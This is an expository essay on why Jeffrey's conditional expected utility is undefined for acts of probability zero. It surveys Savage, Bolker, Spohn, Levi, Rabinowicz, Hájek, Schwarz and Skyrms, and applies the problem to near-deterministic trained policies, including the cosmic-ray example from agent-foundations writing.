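# Expected utility for actions a trained agent almost never takes

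## Jeffrey's rule and why it excludes acts of probability zero

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it cannot be certain what its choices will lead to. Most versions use expected utility. Each possible outcome gets a number, its utility, for how much the agent wants it, and the agent values an act by averaging these numbers, weighting each by the outcome's probability. The versions differ over which probabilities to use. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey used the probability of each outcome given that the agent performs the act. The resulting average is the act's conditional expected utility.

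The probability of an outcome given an act is ordinarily defined only if the act has a probability above zero. Jeffrey's theory therefore gives an act a conditional expected utility only if the act's probability is above zero. This positivity restriction seldom affects people who are still deciding, because they give each option they are considering some chance. But training often produces an agent that takes one action almost always and the alternatives almost never, or never. One can still ask how good those alternatives would have been, and whether the restriction prevents an answer or is a technicality that a better definition would remove.

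### The formula and its denominator

Write A for an act, S for a state of the world that the agent is unsure about, P for probability and u for utility. The conditional expected utility of A is

V(A) = Σ P(S given A) × u(A and S),

where the sum runs over all the states and

P(S given A) = P(A and S) / P(A).

The weights change with the act. According to Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, Jeffrey originally wanted the system to handle cases in which the states are not independent of the acts, without using causal concepts.

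A textbook chapter, *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, has a convenient example. A student is deciding whether to study for an exam. Studying is no fun, so passing is worth 1 to her if she studies and 5 if she doesn't, while failing is worth −8 if she studies and −2 if she doesn't. She is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she doesn't. So

V(study) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1

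V(don't study) = 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6

and studying comes out ahead.

These conditional probabilities are ratios, and the restriction comes from what they are ratios of. Suppose the student thinks it 60% likely that she will study. Her probabilities for the four combinations are then:

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| Don't study | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.40 |

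Dividing each row by its total gives 0.9 and 0.1 for studying, and 0.2 and 0.8 for not studying. The 60% doesn't affect the values. If she had put her chance of studying at 1%, the top row would hold 0.009 and 0.001, and dividing by its total would still give 0.9 and 0.1.

Now let her be certain that she won't study. P(study) is zero, and since "study and pass" cannot be more probable than "study", both entries in the top row are zero as well. The formula becomes

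V(study) = (0 × 1 + 0 × (−8)) / 0 = 0/0.

Multiplying out gives 0 × V(study) = 0, which is true whether V(study) is 0.1, −8 or a million, so we can't conclude that studying is worth nothing. The student may well still believe that she would probably pass if she studied, but the table no longer records that belief. The philosopher Alan Hájek objects more generally that the ratio definition of conditional probability gives no answer when the condition has probability zero, even though the conditional probability may be well defined. Other definitions do cover this case.

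### Savage's acts have no probabilities

The problem arises only because Jeffrey assigns probabilities to acts. He treats an act as a proposition, such as "I study tonight", just as "it rains tomorrow" is a proposition. The agent has a degree of belief in each and a degree of desire for each. An act differs from other propositions only in that the agent can make it true.

Leonard Savage, whose *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) gave economists their best-known theory of choice under uncertainty, kept the two apart. In Savage's theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains, an act is a function that assigns an outcome to every state of the world. The value of an act f is

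U(f) = Σ P(s) × u(f(s)).

Only states have probabilities here. The student can put her problem in this form if she chooses states that don't depend on what she does: she would pass either way (probability 0.2), she would pass only if she studied (0.7), or she would fail either way (0.1). Studying leads to a pass in the first two states, so it is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1. Not studying leads to a pass only in the first, so it is worth 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6. These values match Jeffrey's, and she doesn't have to estimate how likely she is to study. A state of probability zero just adds zero to the sum, whereas Jeffrey's formula divides by the probability of the act and is undefined when that probability is zero.

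Savage's approach has drawbacks of its own. The student can use the three states only if she takes her own choice to be no evidence about which of them she is in. Savage's proof also requires the agent to have preferences over every function from states to outcomes, however absurd. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an "act" that results in a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, makes the same point with a gamble on which tomorrow's weather depends on a coin toss. The agent has to imagine being offered this gamble and rank it, even though coins don't control the weather. Jeffrey's agent keeps her actual beliefs about what causes what, and Broome reports that Jeffrey regarded this as his theory's main advantage. Excluding things the agent rules out is therefore part of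 the theory's appeal, and it becomes awkward only when one of those things is an act she could perform.

### What happens to a null act in Bolker's theorem

The formal basis of Jeffrey's theory is a representation theorem that the mathematician Ethan Bolker presented in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967). The theorem proves that if an agent's preferences obey certain axioms, some combination of probabilities and utilities reproduces them. The propositions form a Boolean algebra, a collection closed under "not" and "or". The algebra is complete, meaning that it contains the disjunction of any set of mutually exclusive members, even an infinite set. It is also atomless, meaning that every proposition except the contradiction splits into narrower ones, for instance according to how some coin would land. The agent ranks every proposition in the algebra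 except the contradiction.

The averaging axiom excludes acts of probability zero from the ranking, although at first only the contradiction seems to be excluded. Under this axiom, if an agent prefers A to B and the two cannot both be true, then "A or B" must rank strictly between them. This is reasonable, because news that one of the two will happen is worse than news of the better one and better than news of the worse one.

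Suppose the student is certain to study but gives not studying some value x below 0.1. The value of "study or don't study" is the probability-weighted average (1 × 0.1 + 0 × x) / 1, which is 0.1. That equals the value of studying, but the axiom requires it to be strictly lower. If x is above 0.1, the axiom requires it to be strictly higher, and the average is still 0.1. Setting x at exactly 0.1 makes her indifferent and avoids the conflict for that pair. But "study and pass" is worth 1 and "study and fail" is worth −8, both exclude not studying, and x cannot equal both. Broome concludes that, in general, every proposition in Bolker's framework other than the contradiction has a probability above zero. A null act therefore has no position in the ranking, not even at the bottom or at a neutral point in the middle.

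The exclusion matters mathematically because Bolker defines utilities as quotients. His symposium notes, *The Logic of Decision* (1998), which share the title of Jeffrey's book, define an act's desirability as value(A) / prob(A), where value(A) is the sum of the utilities of all the ways A could come true, each weighted by its probability. If A has probability zero, the numerator and denominator are both zero, so the quotient is undefined. Excluding such propositions ensures that the quotient is defined wherever the agent has a preference.

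Broome also reports Bolker's defense of the exclusion, which is that propositions to which a person gives probability zero can simply be left out. Broome allows that this may be all right for one person. But his own paper compares many people's preferences over a single algebra, and leaving propositions out of that algebra assumes that everyone gives probability zero to the same ones, which is a substantive claim about their beliefs.

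For an agent with fixed habits, the defence causes a problem even when there is only one person. An algebra is closed under "not" and "or", so one cannot delete a single proposition and keep the rest as they were. Leaving out "I don't study" means treating it as the contradiction, which makes "I study" the same proposition as the tautology. The value of studying is then the value of things as they stand, and the algebra contains no other act to compare it with. This treatment seems right for a proposition the agent thinks impossible, such as that a coin governs the weather, but wrong for one she could make true by acting differently. Bolker's theorem cannot distinguish the two cases, because both propositions have probability zero.

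*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) keeps this arrangement, defining probability on the whole algebra and utility on everything except the impossible proposition. It covers agents who examine an act more closely and split it into finer versions. London and Mohseni assume that the agent does not expect this examination to show that the act is impossible or certain. They need the assumption for the same reason the student did, because the probability of a finer version given the original act is a ratio with the act's probability as its denominator.

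### Jeffrey's own position

Jeffrey agrees with Bolker. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the preference ordering in his theory includes only propositions that the agent considers possible, meaning that she gives them a probability above zero. His later chapter *Decision* helps to explain why this seldom troubled him. There he writes the desirability of A as E(u | A), the expectation of utility given A, and calculates it from the agent's probabilities *before* she decides which option to make true. The option A corresponds to the distribution P(– | A), which he notes gives probability zero to the states in which she chooses something else. If she calculated desirabilities from that distribution after choosing A, those of all the rejected options would be undefined.

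Jeffrey also has deliberation raise the probability of the chosen act only to "near 1", and he says no act had so high a probability at the start. When he discusses choosing between two options according to whether some condition holds, he again sets the relevant probabilities near 1 rather than at 1, because the agent may be mistaken about the condition, bungle the attempt, or revise the decision.

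This suits a person who begins undecided and ends nearly sure. It suits a trained agent less well, because the agent can be nearly sure from its first step and so have no earlier, undecided state from which to take the conditional expectations.

### Policies that almost never take an action

A policy is the rule, learned or given, that assigns a probability to each action in each situation. Many learned policies compute a score for every action and turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises the number e to each score and divides by the total. Take two actions whose scores differ by 14. The weaker one gets probability

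1 / (1 + e¹⁴) = 1 / 1,202,605,

a little under one in a million. A policy that gives one action a probability close to one in most situations is near-deterministic.

If the agent instead always takes the action with the top score, the weaker action has probability exactly zero, and Jeffrey's formula no longer gives it a value as it did under softmax. Yet the scores are the same under both rules, and an observer who watched a thousand decisions would almost certainly see no difference. Whether the probability is zero can also depend on the computer's arithmetic. With a score gap of 140, the softmax probability is about 10⁻⁶¹, which is too small for standard single-precision arithmetic to represent, so the computer stores it as zero.

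These figures are sampling probabilities, the chances that the policy selects each action. Jeffrey's P is an act credence, the agent's degree of belief that it will perform the act, and philosophers dispute whether a deliberating agent should have act credences. Dividing by a small probability has the same arithmetic effect in either case.

Positivity can fail in two ways. In a strict failure, the act has probability exactly zero and the ratio is undefined. In a practical failure, the act has a positive probability, but one too small for anyone to fix or estimate reliably. Suppose the student has a one-in-1.2-million chance of studying and is still 90% confident of passing if she does. Her value for studying is still 0.1. Shifting one ten-millionth of probability from "study and pass" to "study and fail", an error far too small to notice in most models, lowers her conditional probability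 of passing from 0.90 to about 0.78. The value of studying then falls from 0.1 to about −0.98, which is below the value of not studying. More data or finer arithmetic can repair a practical failure like this one. Neither can repair a strict failure, because the act never occurs and the ratio has no value to compute.

If preferences are the only evidence for an act credence, its exact size may not be settled. Bolker's uniqueness theorem, as Broome sets it out, allows many probability functions to fit the same preferences. If the utility of the tautology is set to zero, we can multiply the probability of every proposition A by 1 + cU(A), for any constant c that keeps this factor positive throughout, and adjust the utilities to match. With c = 0.1 and all utilities above −10, an act of utility 5 becomes 1.5 times as probable, while an act of utility −9 keeps a tenth of its probability. Because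 the factor is always positive, it never reduces a nonzero probability to zero. So preferences can establish that an act's probability is not zero without determining how close to zero it is. Preferences fix the probabilities only when utilities are unbounded both above and below.

### Four questions about an untaken act

Four questions about such acts are easy to run together.

Jeffrey's ratio defines an expected utility for an act with a probability of one in a million, but not for an act with probability zero, because that would mean dividing by zero.

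A theorist could fill the gaps in Jeffrey's formula by stipulating a value for every act of probability zero, but the agent's probabilities would not determine which value to choose. Because 0 × V = 0 for every V, a value of 50 would fit those probabilities exactly as well as a value of zero.

An action with the softmax probability above has a single well-defined conditional expected utility, but there may be no data from which to estimate it. A log of a million decisions has about a 44% chance of containing no instance of the action. If it contains none, any number an analyst reports comes from assumptions about how the untaken action resembles the taken ones.

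Finally, it is disputed whether a chooser should compare acts by their conditional expected utility. According to evidential decision theory (EDT), one should choose the act with the highest conditional expected utility. According to causal decision theory (CDT), one should choose the act whose expected causal consequences are best. Broome illustrates the disagreement with a case from the philosopher David Lewis, in which you and a twin who thinks much as you do each choose, separately, to act nice or nasty. You each get 5 if both are nice and 1 if both are nasty; if only one of you is nasty, that one gets 7 and the other gets nothing. If you are 90% confident that your twin's choice will match yours, acting nice has a conditional expected utility of 4.5 and acting nasty 1.6, so under EDT you should act nice. But your choice has no influence on your twin's, and you get more by acting nasty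 whichever she chooses, so under CDT you should act nasty. Broome keeps conditional expected utility as a measure of how good it would be if you acted nice, but grants that the objections to it as a guide to decision may be cogent. If he is right to separate the two, a chooser could go wrong by acting on the conditional expected utility of an untaken act, even if that value is defined, unique and well supported by data.

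## Whose probability must be above zero

Jeffrey's formula is undefined when the probability of the act is zero. For a trained agent, that probability could be the agent's own credence that it will perform the act, the policy's probability of sampling the act, or an outside observer's prediction of what the agent will do. The three can differ for the same act at the same moment.

### One route, three probabilities

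Suppose a routing program chooses whether a delivery van takes the motorway or the back road. It reads a traffic feed, scores both routes and always outputs the route with the higher score. This morning the motorway is clear and scores higher, so the sampling probability of the back road is exactly zero.

The warehouse manager hasn't seen the feed or the scores. She knows that the motorway jams one morning in five and that the program picks the back road only on those mornings, so her probability for the back road is 0.2, which is justified given what she knows. The program may have no act credence. It stores two scores and applies a rule to them, and neither the scores nor the rule is a belief about which route it will output.

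When an agent evaluates its own options, Jeffrey's formula requires the agent's credence that it will perform an act to be above zero. A sampling probability of zero therefore makes the act's expected utility undefined only if the agent knows of it and sets its credence to match. If an agent is wrongly certain that it will never take the back road, the expected utility of taking it is undefined even if the agent's policy picks that road one time in ten.

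The manager's 0.2 is a poor substitute. Suppose the back road gets the van there on time with probability 0.9 when the motorway is clear, but only 0.5 when the motorway is jammed and other drivers divert. Since the program takes the back road only on jammed mornings, her ratio is 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.5. That is correct for mornings when the program picks the back road, but this morning the motorway is clear, so the figure should be 0.9. If she reads the feed to correct this, her probability for the back road falls to zero and her ratio becomes undefined too. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the claim that even full information about a free agent who doesn't randomise would not always let an observer predict her choice. Even if that is true of free agents, anyone who has this program's scores can work out its output.

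### Spohn's case against act credences

Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, holds that an adequate decision model contains no explicit or implicit subjective probabilities for acts, except trivial ones such as the probability of an act given itself. He uses "act" to mean something the model treats as wholly under the agent's control. Walking somewhere counts as an act if the model ignores everything that might stop the agent on the way.

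His main reason is that such probabilities play no part in the decision. The agent considers what each act would lead to and how much she would like that result, then takes the act she likes most, regardless of its probability. Her act credences therefore could not be inferred from her choices or preferences.

He also argues from betting. We usually measure how strongly someone believes something by the odds at which she will bet on it. For the student, studying is worth 0.1 and not studying is worth −0.6. If she is offered a bet that costs 2 and pays 3 if she doesn't study, the net gain of 1 raises the value of not studying to 0.4, so she takes the bet and doesn't study. If the bet instead costs 0.2 and pays 0.3, the value of not studying rises only to −0.5, so she refuses the bet and studies. Both bets cost two-thirds of what they pay, and someone betting small sums on rain would treat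 them alike. The student's choices depend on the size of the gain, so they don't reveal any probability of her studying.

People do say things like "I'm very unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter". Spohn takes this as a prediction about the speaker's circumstances, namely that he probably won't face a situation in which shorts are the best choice. Once he has to decide whether to put them on, the remark is out of place.

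The principle also rules out probabilities for anything that depends on the act. If the student had a probability of passing, anyone could work out her probability of studying:

P(study) = [P(pass) − P(pass given don't study)] / [P(pass given study) − P(pass given don't study)] = (0.62 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.6.

So while she deliberates, she can say how likely she is to pass if she studies and how likely if she doesn't, but not how likely she is to pass overall.

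Spohn accordingly rejects Jeffrey's model and prefers one from the decision theorist Peter Fishburn. In Fishburn's model each act f has its own probability distribution P_f over consequences c, and its value is

U(f) = Σ P_f(c) × V(c),

where V(c) is the utility of the consequence. The student has one distribution for studying, with a 0.9 chance of passing, and another for not studying, with a 0.2 chance. Neither is a ratio. If she becomes certain that she won't study, both distributions stay as they were and studying is still worth 0.1. On this view the positivity restriction is an artefact of defining P(S given A) as a ratio.

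The model has two drawbacks. First, "Study or don't study" no longer has an expected utility, because averaging the two acts would require a probability for each. Second, Bolker had derived a single probability distribution from an agent's preferences alone, but Spohn thought it hopeless to derive a whole family of distributions that way. Fishburn and a co-author managed it only by assuming some probabilities from outside the agent's preferences, which Spohn counts as a weaker result. He doesn't think the model fails for lack of a theorem, since he thinks a theoretical quantity can be meaningful even if preferences don't define it.

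### Levi's argument from empty choice

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, reached much the same conclusion through a different argument. He begins with a weak thesis, that someone choosing among options must regard each as a serious possibility, meaning that nothing she fully believes rules it out. He then argues for a strong thesis, that she should not assign probabilities to her options at all.

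Suppose the student prefers studying, and someone offers her a bet that pays 1 if she studies. She would pay any price up to 1, because she can take the bet, study and lose nothing. Her betting rate for studying is therefore 1. If her credence equals her betting rate, she is certain that she will study, and by the weak thesis not studying is no longer an option. The same argument applies to every choice, so only the best options remain available and a theory of rational choice never has anything to exclude. Levi gives up the act credences to avoid this result.

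He doesn't claim that they are contradictory. He says an agent could have them, but they would be "a useless epiphenomenon as far as deliberation is concerned". He also doesn't object to people predicting choices they are not currently making, including their own future ones.

Under Levi's weak thesis, an option can have probability zero and still be a serious possibility. He compares this to an endless series of fair coin tosses. The proportion of heads converges to one half with probability 1, but nothing we believe rules out a series in which it doesn't. So even someone who insists on assigning probabilities need not conclude that an act with probability zero is impossible. Jeffrey's formula gives no value to such an act, whether or not it is possible.

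According to Levi, the theories that survive his argument calculate an option's value from the probabilities of its consequences given that option, without specifying a probability for the option itself. He notes that they yield the same expected utilities as Jeffrey's theory. They also yield expected utilities in cases where Jeffrey's theory does not.

### Rabinowicz, Hájek and Joyce

Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, objects that being willing to do two things together does not imply being willing to do each, considered on its own. The student may be willing to bet and study without being willing to bet, because she may doubt that she would go on to study. He compares a driver stuck behind a slow vehicle, who is willing to change lanes and accelerate but would be unwise to accelerate if he doubted that he would change lanes. Levi replies that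 his set-up treats betting and studying as a single option, so the doubt cannot arise. This seems right about the set-up, but then the betting rate of 1 reflects the student's control over what she does and may be no evidence of what she believed beforehand.

Rabinowicz accepts that a deliberating agent has no ordinary betting rates for her options and concludes that credences are not always betting rates. He describes an unusual bet that would reveal such credences. The student agrees to a price and a payout without knowing whether she will have to buy the bet or sell it, so agreeing gives her no extra motive to study or not. If she judges the deal by its worst case, she accepts only when neither side has a negative expected value, which happens only when the price divided by the payout equals her probability of studying. Rabinowicz concedes that people are rarely so uncertain about which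 side they will be on.

He answers the complaint that act credences serve no purpose by saying that an agent may have formed one last week, on good evidence, and needs a reason to discard it today. He also argues that they are useful because an agent can spend less time on options she is unlikely to take. And they explain why some deliberation never settles. In one story, a man must choose between two cities and believes that Death awaits him in whichever he picks, so the more he leans towards one city, the better the other looks.

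In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), Hájek objects to the gaps that the strong thesis leaves in an agent's probabilities. He argues that they would threaten the ratio formula and much else in the theory of rational belief, and that the case for them fails. He points out that, on the strong thesis, onlookers can assign a probability to your choice but you cannot, even though you know more about your own intentions. Your probability would also have to disappear when you start deliberating and return when you stop, with no new evidence to explain either change.

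Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that gaps of this sort are common. A detective who was 75% confident at noon that the butler did it, and is now working through new evidence, has no settled confidence to report until she finishes. Onlookers who haven't seen the evidence can still have theirs. This makes the gaps less alarming, but Liu and Price allow that one could equally describe the detective as still 75% confident until she finishes. They think much of the dispute depends on what one chooses to call a credence.

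The philosopher James Joyce also rejects Levi's thesis and holds that agents have beliefs about their own present choices. But he adds that a deliberating agent is entitled to ignore any evidence about what she is likely to do. In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (2019), Liu and Price argue that this leaves him and Levi disagreeing mainly over words, because Joyce counts as beliefs some states that others count as intentions. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) concludes that the usual arguments against self-prediction don't justify banning it from deliberation altogether.

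If act credences are legitimate and the ratio formula stands, an agent who becomes certain of her choice can no longer evaluate the alternatives. This fits badly with Joyce's position, because an agent entitled to ignore the evidence that she will study should still be able to assign a value to not studying when that evidence becomes conclusive. One can accept act credences and still deny that an act needs a positive credence to have a value. Rabinowicz leaves room for this by suggesting that conditional probabilities need to agree with the ratio only where the act's probability is above zero, which allows them to exist where it is zero. Liu and Price report that Frank Ramsey had already remarked in 1929 that one can have a degree of belief in q given p without a definite degree of belief in p, where p is something one could do. Formal theories that take conditional probability as basic make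 this precise.

### Schwarz's virtual options

Both sides in this dispute describe options with ordinary propositions such as "I study tonight". Schwarz (2020) argues in *Objects of Choice* that these are the wrong objects of choice. Suppose you think there is a small chance that you are paralysed, and you would hate to be. If you raise your arms, you are certainly not paralysed. This makes raising them look like an excellent idea, even though your wish not to be paralysed is no reason to do it. Redescribing the option as "I decide to raise my arms" doesn't fully solve the problem, because you can be unsure what you have decided, or whether you can decide it.

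Schwarz proposes adding new elements to the agent's probability model to represent its options. His example is a robot with a set of motor commands. For each command X, the model contains a "virtual" proposition X*, which has no descriptive content and does not logically imply anything about the world. The robot learns from experience what tends to follow each virtual proposition, for instance that, given X*, it moves left with probability 0.9 and otherwise stays where it is. When the robot selects X* through deliberation, it becomes certain of X* and command X goes to the motors.

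Virtual options don't remove the positivity restriction by themselves. If the robot is certain that it won't move left, P(X*) must be zero, because the probability of moving left is at least 0.9 × P(X*). The ratio formula then fails for X* just as it failed for "I study". But Schwarz observes that designers of such robots usually store a transition model, which gives the probability of each next state for each combination of current state and command. The conditional probabilities are entries in this model, so they aren't calculated by dividing by the probability of a command.

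He also defines availability without using probability, so that a decision is available to an agent if some different combination of beliefs and desires would have led to it. By an analogous test, the back road is available to the routing program this morning, since different scores would have led the program to choose it. Controlling the weather by tossing a coin is not available to anyone. Unlike Bolker's theorem, this definition can distinguish an act that an agent never performs from something the agent thinks impossible.

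### Choosing an act and performing it

Jeffrey kept act credences but distinguished choosing an act from performing it. The student may decide to study and then fall asleep, so she can be certain of her decision while her probability of studying stays slightly below 1. Not studying then has a probability above zero and a defined value.

Once she has decided to study, the remaining ways of not studying are mostly failures to carry out the decision, such as falling asleep over her books. The value of not studying is then mostly the value of those failures, but she wanted to compare studying with deciding to take the evening off.

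Jeffrey used the distinction for another purpose, a test he called ratifiability. A decision is ratifiable if the chosen act still looks best by the probabilities the agent expects to have once she has settled on it. Skyrms gives it a precise form. Let K range over states that the agent's act cannot influence, and define the value of B on the supposition that A is chosen as

U(B given A) = Σ P(K given A) × u(B and K).

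Then A is ratifiable if U(A given A) is at least as high as U(B given A) for every alternative B.

Take the twins again, with a 90% chance that their choices match. On the supposition that you act nice, acting nice is worth 4.5, as before, but

U(nasty given nice) = 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 1 = 6.4

so acting nice is not ratifiable. On the supposition that you act nasty, acting nasty is worth 1.6, as before, and acting nice only 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.5, so acting nasty is ratifiable.

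These probabilities are conditional only on the supposed act. An agent certain to act nasty can therefore compute both 1.6 and 0.5, even though acting nice has probability zero, and confirm that its habit passes the test. But it can't test acting nice, because P(K given nice) is then undefined. Skyrms warns against replacing U with Jeffrey's V, because the alternatives to an act with probability 1 have no V. Keeping the chosen act's probability just below 1 would restore those values, but he notes that your act can then remain correlated with your twin's after the decision, for instance if you both tend to slip at the same time.

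### A trained policy, with and without self-prediction

A softmax policy computes its action probabilities last, and no earlier step uses them. Spohn's claim that act probabilities play no role in choice is contentious when applied to people, but it correctly describes this procedure.

Suppose each score estimates how well things would go if the system took that action. The system then holds a separate value for each action, much as in Fishburn's model. An action keeps its score even if its sampling probability falls to zero, so the positivity restriction never applies. Whether the score is accurate for an action the system never takes depends on how training produced that score. Some policies' scores only make actions more or less likely and don't estimate results, so an analyst has to get P(S given A) from another source.

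Anyone who accepts act credences as legitimate still has to say what in such a policy represents them. One could stipulate that the policy's credence in each action equals the probability of sampling that action. Actions with probability zero would then have undefined values, but only because of the stipulation. Oddly, rounding an action's probability from 10⁻⁶¹ down to zero would also make its value undefined.

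The situation changes if the system predicts its own actions. Liu and Price imagine an agent who carries a digital assistant that keeps up-to-date probabilities for what the agent will do next. If the routing program had a component like this, it would soon learn to assign the back road a probability at or near zero on clear mornings. If the part that scores routes never uses this prediction, the scores stay the same. Rabinowicz describes a similar arrangement, in which one module of the mind forms credences and another makes choices without access to the first module's predictions about the current choice. But the program might instead have a single model covering both traffic and its own actions, and value each route by conditioning that model on taking the route. In that case, once the predicted probability of taking the back road reaches zero, the back road has no defined value and the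 program can't compare the two routes.

Self-prediction can also do harm when the predicted probability is low but still above zero. Rabinowicz's advice to spend less effort on improbable options is sensible for a busy person, but a program that follows it may stop scoring the back road because it predicts it won't go that way, and then never go that way because the road has no score. The prediction would come true even on a morning when the back road was better.

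An agent can also come to assign an act probability zero by reasoning about itself. Skyrms considers a decision-maker who knows that she will choose an act with the highest expected utility, calculated over states she can't influence, and who knows how she would break any tie. He proves that she must already give every unratifiable act probability zero. In the twins case, she is therefore certain from the start that she won't act nice. The expected utility of 4.5 that led Jeffrey's rule to recommend acting nice is then undefined, and his rule no longer conflicts with the causal one because it has only one act left to evaluate.

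Self-knowledge can leave you uncertain about which act you will choose. In another of Skyrms's cases, a demon predicts which of two acts you will choose and attaches a penalty to it, 50 for the first act and 100 for the second. Neither act is ratifiable, since settling on either makes the other look better. If you know that you will maximise expected utility but not how you would break a tie, your probabilities must be 2/3 for the first act and 1/3 for the second, which gives each an expected loss of about 33. Both acts then have positive probability, so Jeffrey's formula gives each a value.

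## What happens to an act's value as its probability approaches zero

The student's value for studying was 0.1 whether she thought she was 60% or only 1% likely to study. When an act's value is the same at every probability above zero, we can use that value to fill the gap at probability zero. Other acts change in value as their probability falls, sometimes enough to reverse a ranking, and the value they approach depends on why they have any probability left.

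### When a small probability does no harm

Suppose the delivery van's back road has a level crossing, which a train blocks one morning in four. Taking the back road is worth 10 if the crossing is open and −2 if it is blocked. The routing program chooses by motorway traffic, which has nothing to do with the trains. The act is then independent of the state of the crossing, which means that for either state S

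P(A and S) = P(A) × P(S).

As long as P(A) is above zero, we can divide by it:

P(S given A) = P(A and S) / P(A) = P(S).

The act's probability cancels, so the back road is worth 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × (−2) = 7 whether the program takes it one morning in ten or one in a billion. If we also require continuity, meaning the value doesn't jump when the probability reaches zero, the value at zero must be 7 too. Savage's formula also gives 7, because once the act's probability cancels, the weights are just the probabilities of the states.

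Independence determines the back road's value at probability zero only if we also assume continuity. When P(A) is zero, the equation for independence becomes 0 = 0, whatever the chance of a blocked crossing given the back road. Someone who rejected continuity could therefore value the back road at −2 without contradicting any of the probabilities. But they would have to explain why the trains should run differently when the program's chance of taking that road falls from one in a billion to zero.

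An act's value stays constant as its probability falls if the probabilities of outcomes given the act stay constant, which is a weaker condition than independence. The student's chance of passing depends on whether she studies, but the value of studying did not change because P(pass given study) stayed at 0.9 while P(study) fell. Jeffrey calls this constancy of conditional probabilities rigidity. In *Decision* he expects it of any genuine decision problem, because a decision-maker treats the probabilities of her options as inputs to her other probabilities. An act's desirability then stays the same throughout deliberation, so its limit as the act's probability approaches zero is that same value.

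Training gives less reason to expect rigidity. It can make an agent much less likely to choose an act for ordinary reasons without changing the chance that a fault produces the same act. Most of the act's remaining probability then comes from faults.

### Choice or malfunction

The following illustration uses invented numbers. An agent's usual act is worth 5. An alternative can come about through ordinary choice, with probability g, in which case it is worth 10. It can also come about through a malfunction, with probability m, in which case it is worth −100 because the damaged agent goes on to do other harm. The two exclude each other, so the alternative has probability g + m and its value is

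V = (10g − 100m) / (g + m).

Let m be one in a billion throughout.

| Probability of ordinary choice (g) | Share of cases due to malfunction | Value of the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.1% | 9.9 |
| One in a billion | 50% | −45 |
| One in a trillion | 99.9% | −99.9 |

The alternative beats the usual act when 10g − 100m > 5(g + m), which simplifies to g > 21m. With these numbers, g has to be above about one in 48 million.

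A softmax policy can cross that line with a modest amount of further training. If the two actions' scores differ by 14, g is about one in 1.2 million and the alternative is worth 9.9. If training widens the gap to 18, g falls to about one in 66 million and the value falls to 3.2, which is below 5. The value falls only because the agent chooses the alternative less often, since the alternative is still worth 10 when the agent chooses it and −100 when a fault produces it.

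The small size of the probabilities is not what does the damage. The formula can also be written

V = 10 − 110 × m / (g + m),

so the value depends only on the share of cases due to malfunction. If g were one in a trillion and m one in a quadrillion, the alternative would be far rarer than anything in the table and still worth 9.9.

If an agent always takes its top-scoring action, the probability g that it samples the alternative is exactly zero. The alternative can still occur through a fault, so Jeffrey's formula gives the outward act a value of −100, but this value reflects only what happens when the agent malfunctions.

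That number is right for predicting events, where an engineer who sees the alternative happen should conclude that something has broken. But it is wrong for the agent's own choice, because the agent gets 10 if it picks the alternative in the ordinary way. One remedy is Jeffrey's distinction between choosing an act and performing it. Choosing the alternative is worth 10 at every positive g, so its limit is also 10. But this helps only if faults occur after the choice, and some faults affect the choosing.

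Rankings can reverse at ordinary probabilities too. *Decision* uses a hypothesis of the statistician R. A. Fisher, that a gene variant might incline people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer, with smoking itself harmless. A smoker who thinks it 30% likely that she has the variant puts her chance of cancer at 9.3% if she continues and 2.5% if she quits, and continuing is 1.8 worse than quitting. If she learned that she had the variant, her chance of cancer would be 20% either way, and continuing would be 4.2 better. If she learned that she lacked it, the chance would be 1% either way, and continuing would be 4.96 better. Her probability of continuing would move only from 0.62 to 0.9 in the first case and to 0.5 in the second. The ranking reverses because, once she knows whether she has the variant, continuing is no longer evidence about her genes.

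Jeffrey calls this a "quasi-decision" problem because her probabilities change in response to information about her genes, not through her deliberation. One could exclude the malfunction case on similar grounds, since training changes the probabilities there. That would protect the theory but leave it with no advice for an agent that still has to act.

### The cosmic-ray example

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) raises the zero-probability objection to EDT with the example of a deterministic agent in a deterministic world. Given a sufficiently accurate description of that world, every act except the one the agent will take has probability zero. Conditional expected utility is then defined only for that one act, so it can't identify the best act.

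It is hard to avoid this problem by assuming that the agent doesn't know what it will do. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that standard Bayesian theory assigns probability 1 to every logical truth, so an ideal Bayesian agent that knows its own source code should know its own action. A real agent can't work out every logical truth, but it may still work out what it will do.

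Soares and Fallenstein consider making the agent uncertain about what it will do, and find this unsatisfactory. Suppose an agent is almost certain to take a mediocre act and will take the best one only if cosmic rays hit its circuits. Every act now has a positive probability. But given that the agent takes the best act, its circuits have been damaged and it would pay a lot to have itself reset, so the best act looks bad and EDT may recommend the mediocre one. They conclude that the underlying problem is conditioning on the act, rather than the undefined ratio. Conditioning brings in whatever would in fact have caused the act, and those causes may have no bearing on what would follow if the agent simply chose it.

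Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that nearly always takes the left of two paths. It reasons that it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged it, and that this damage would have many other bad consequences. They say the agent has gone wrong if this reasoning is itself why it always goes left.

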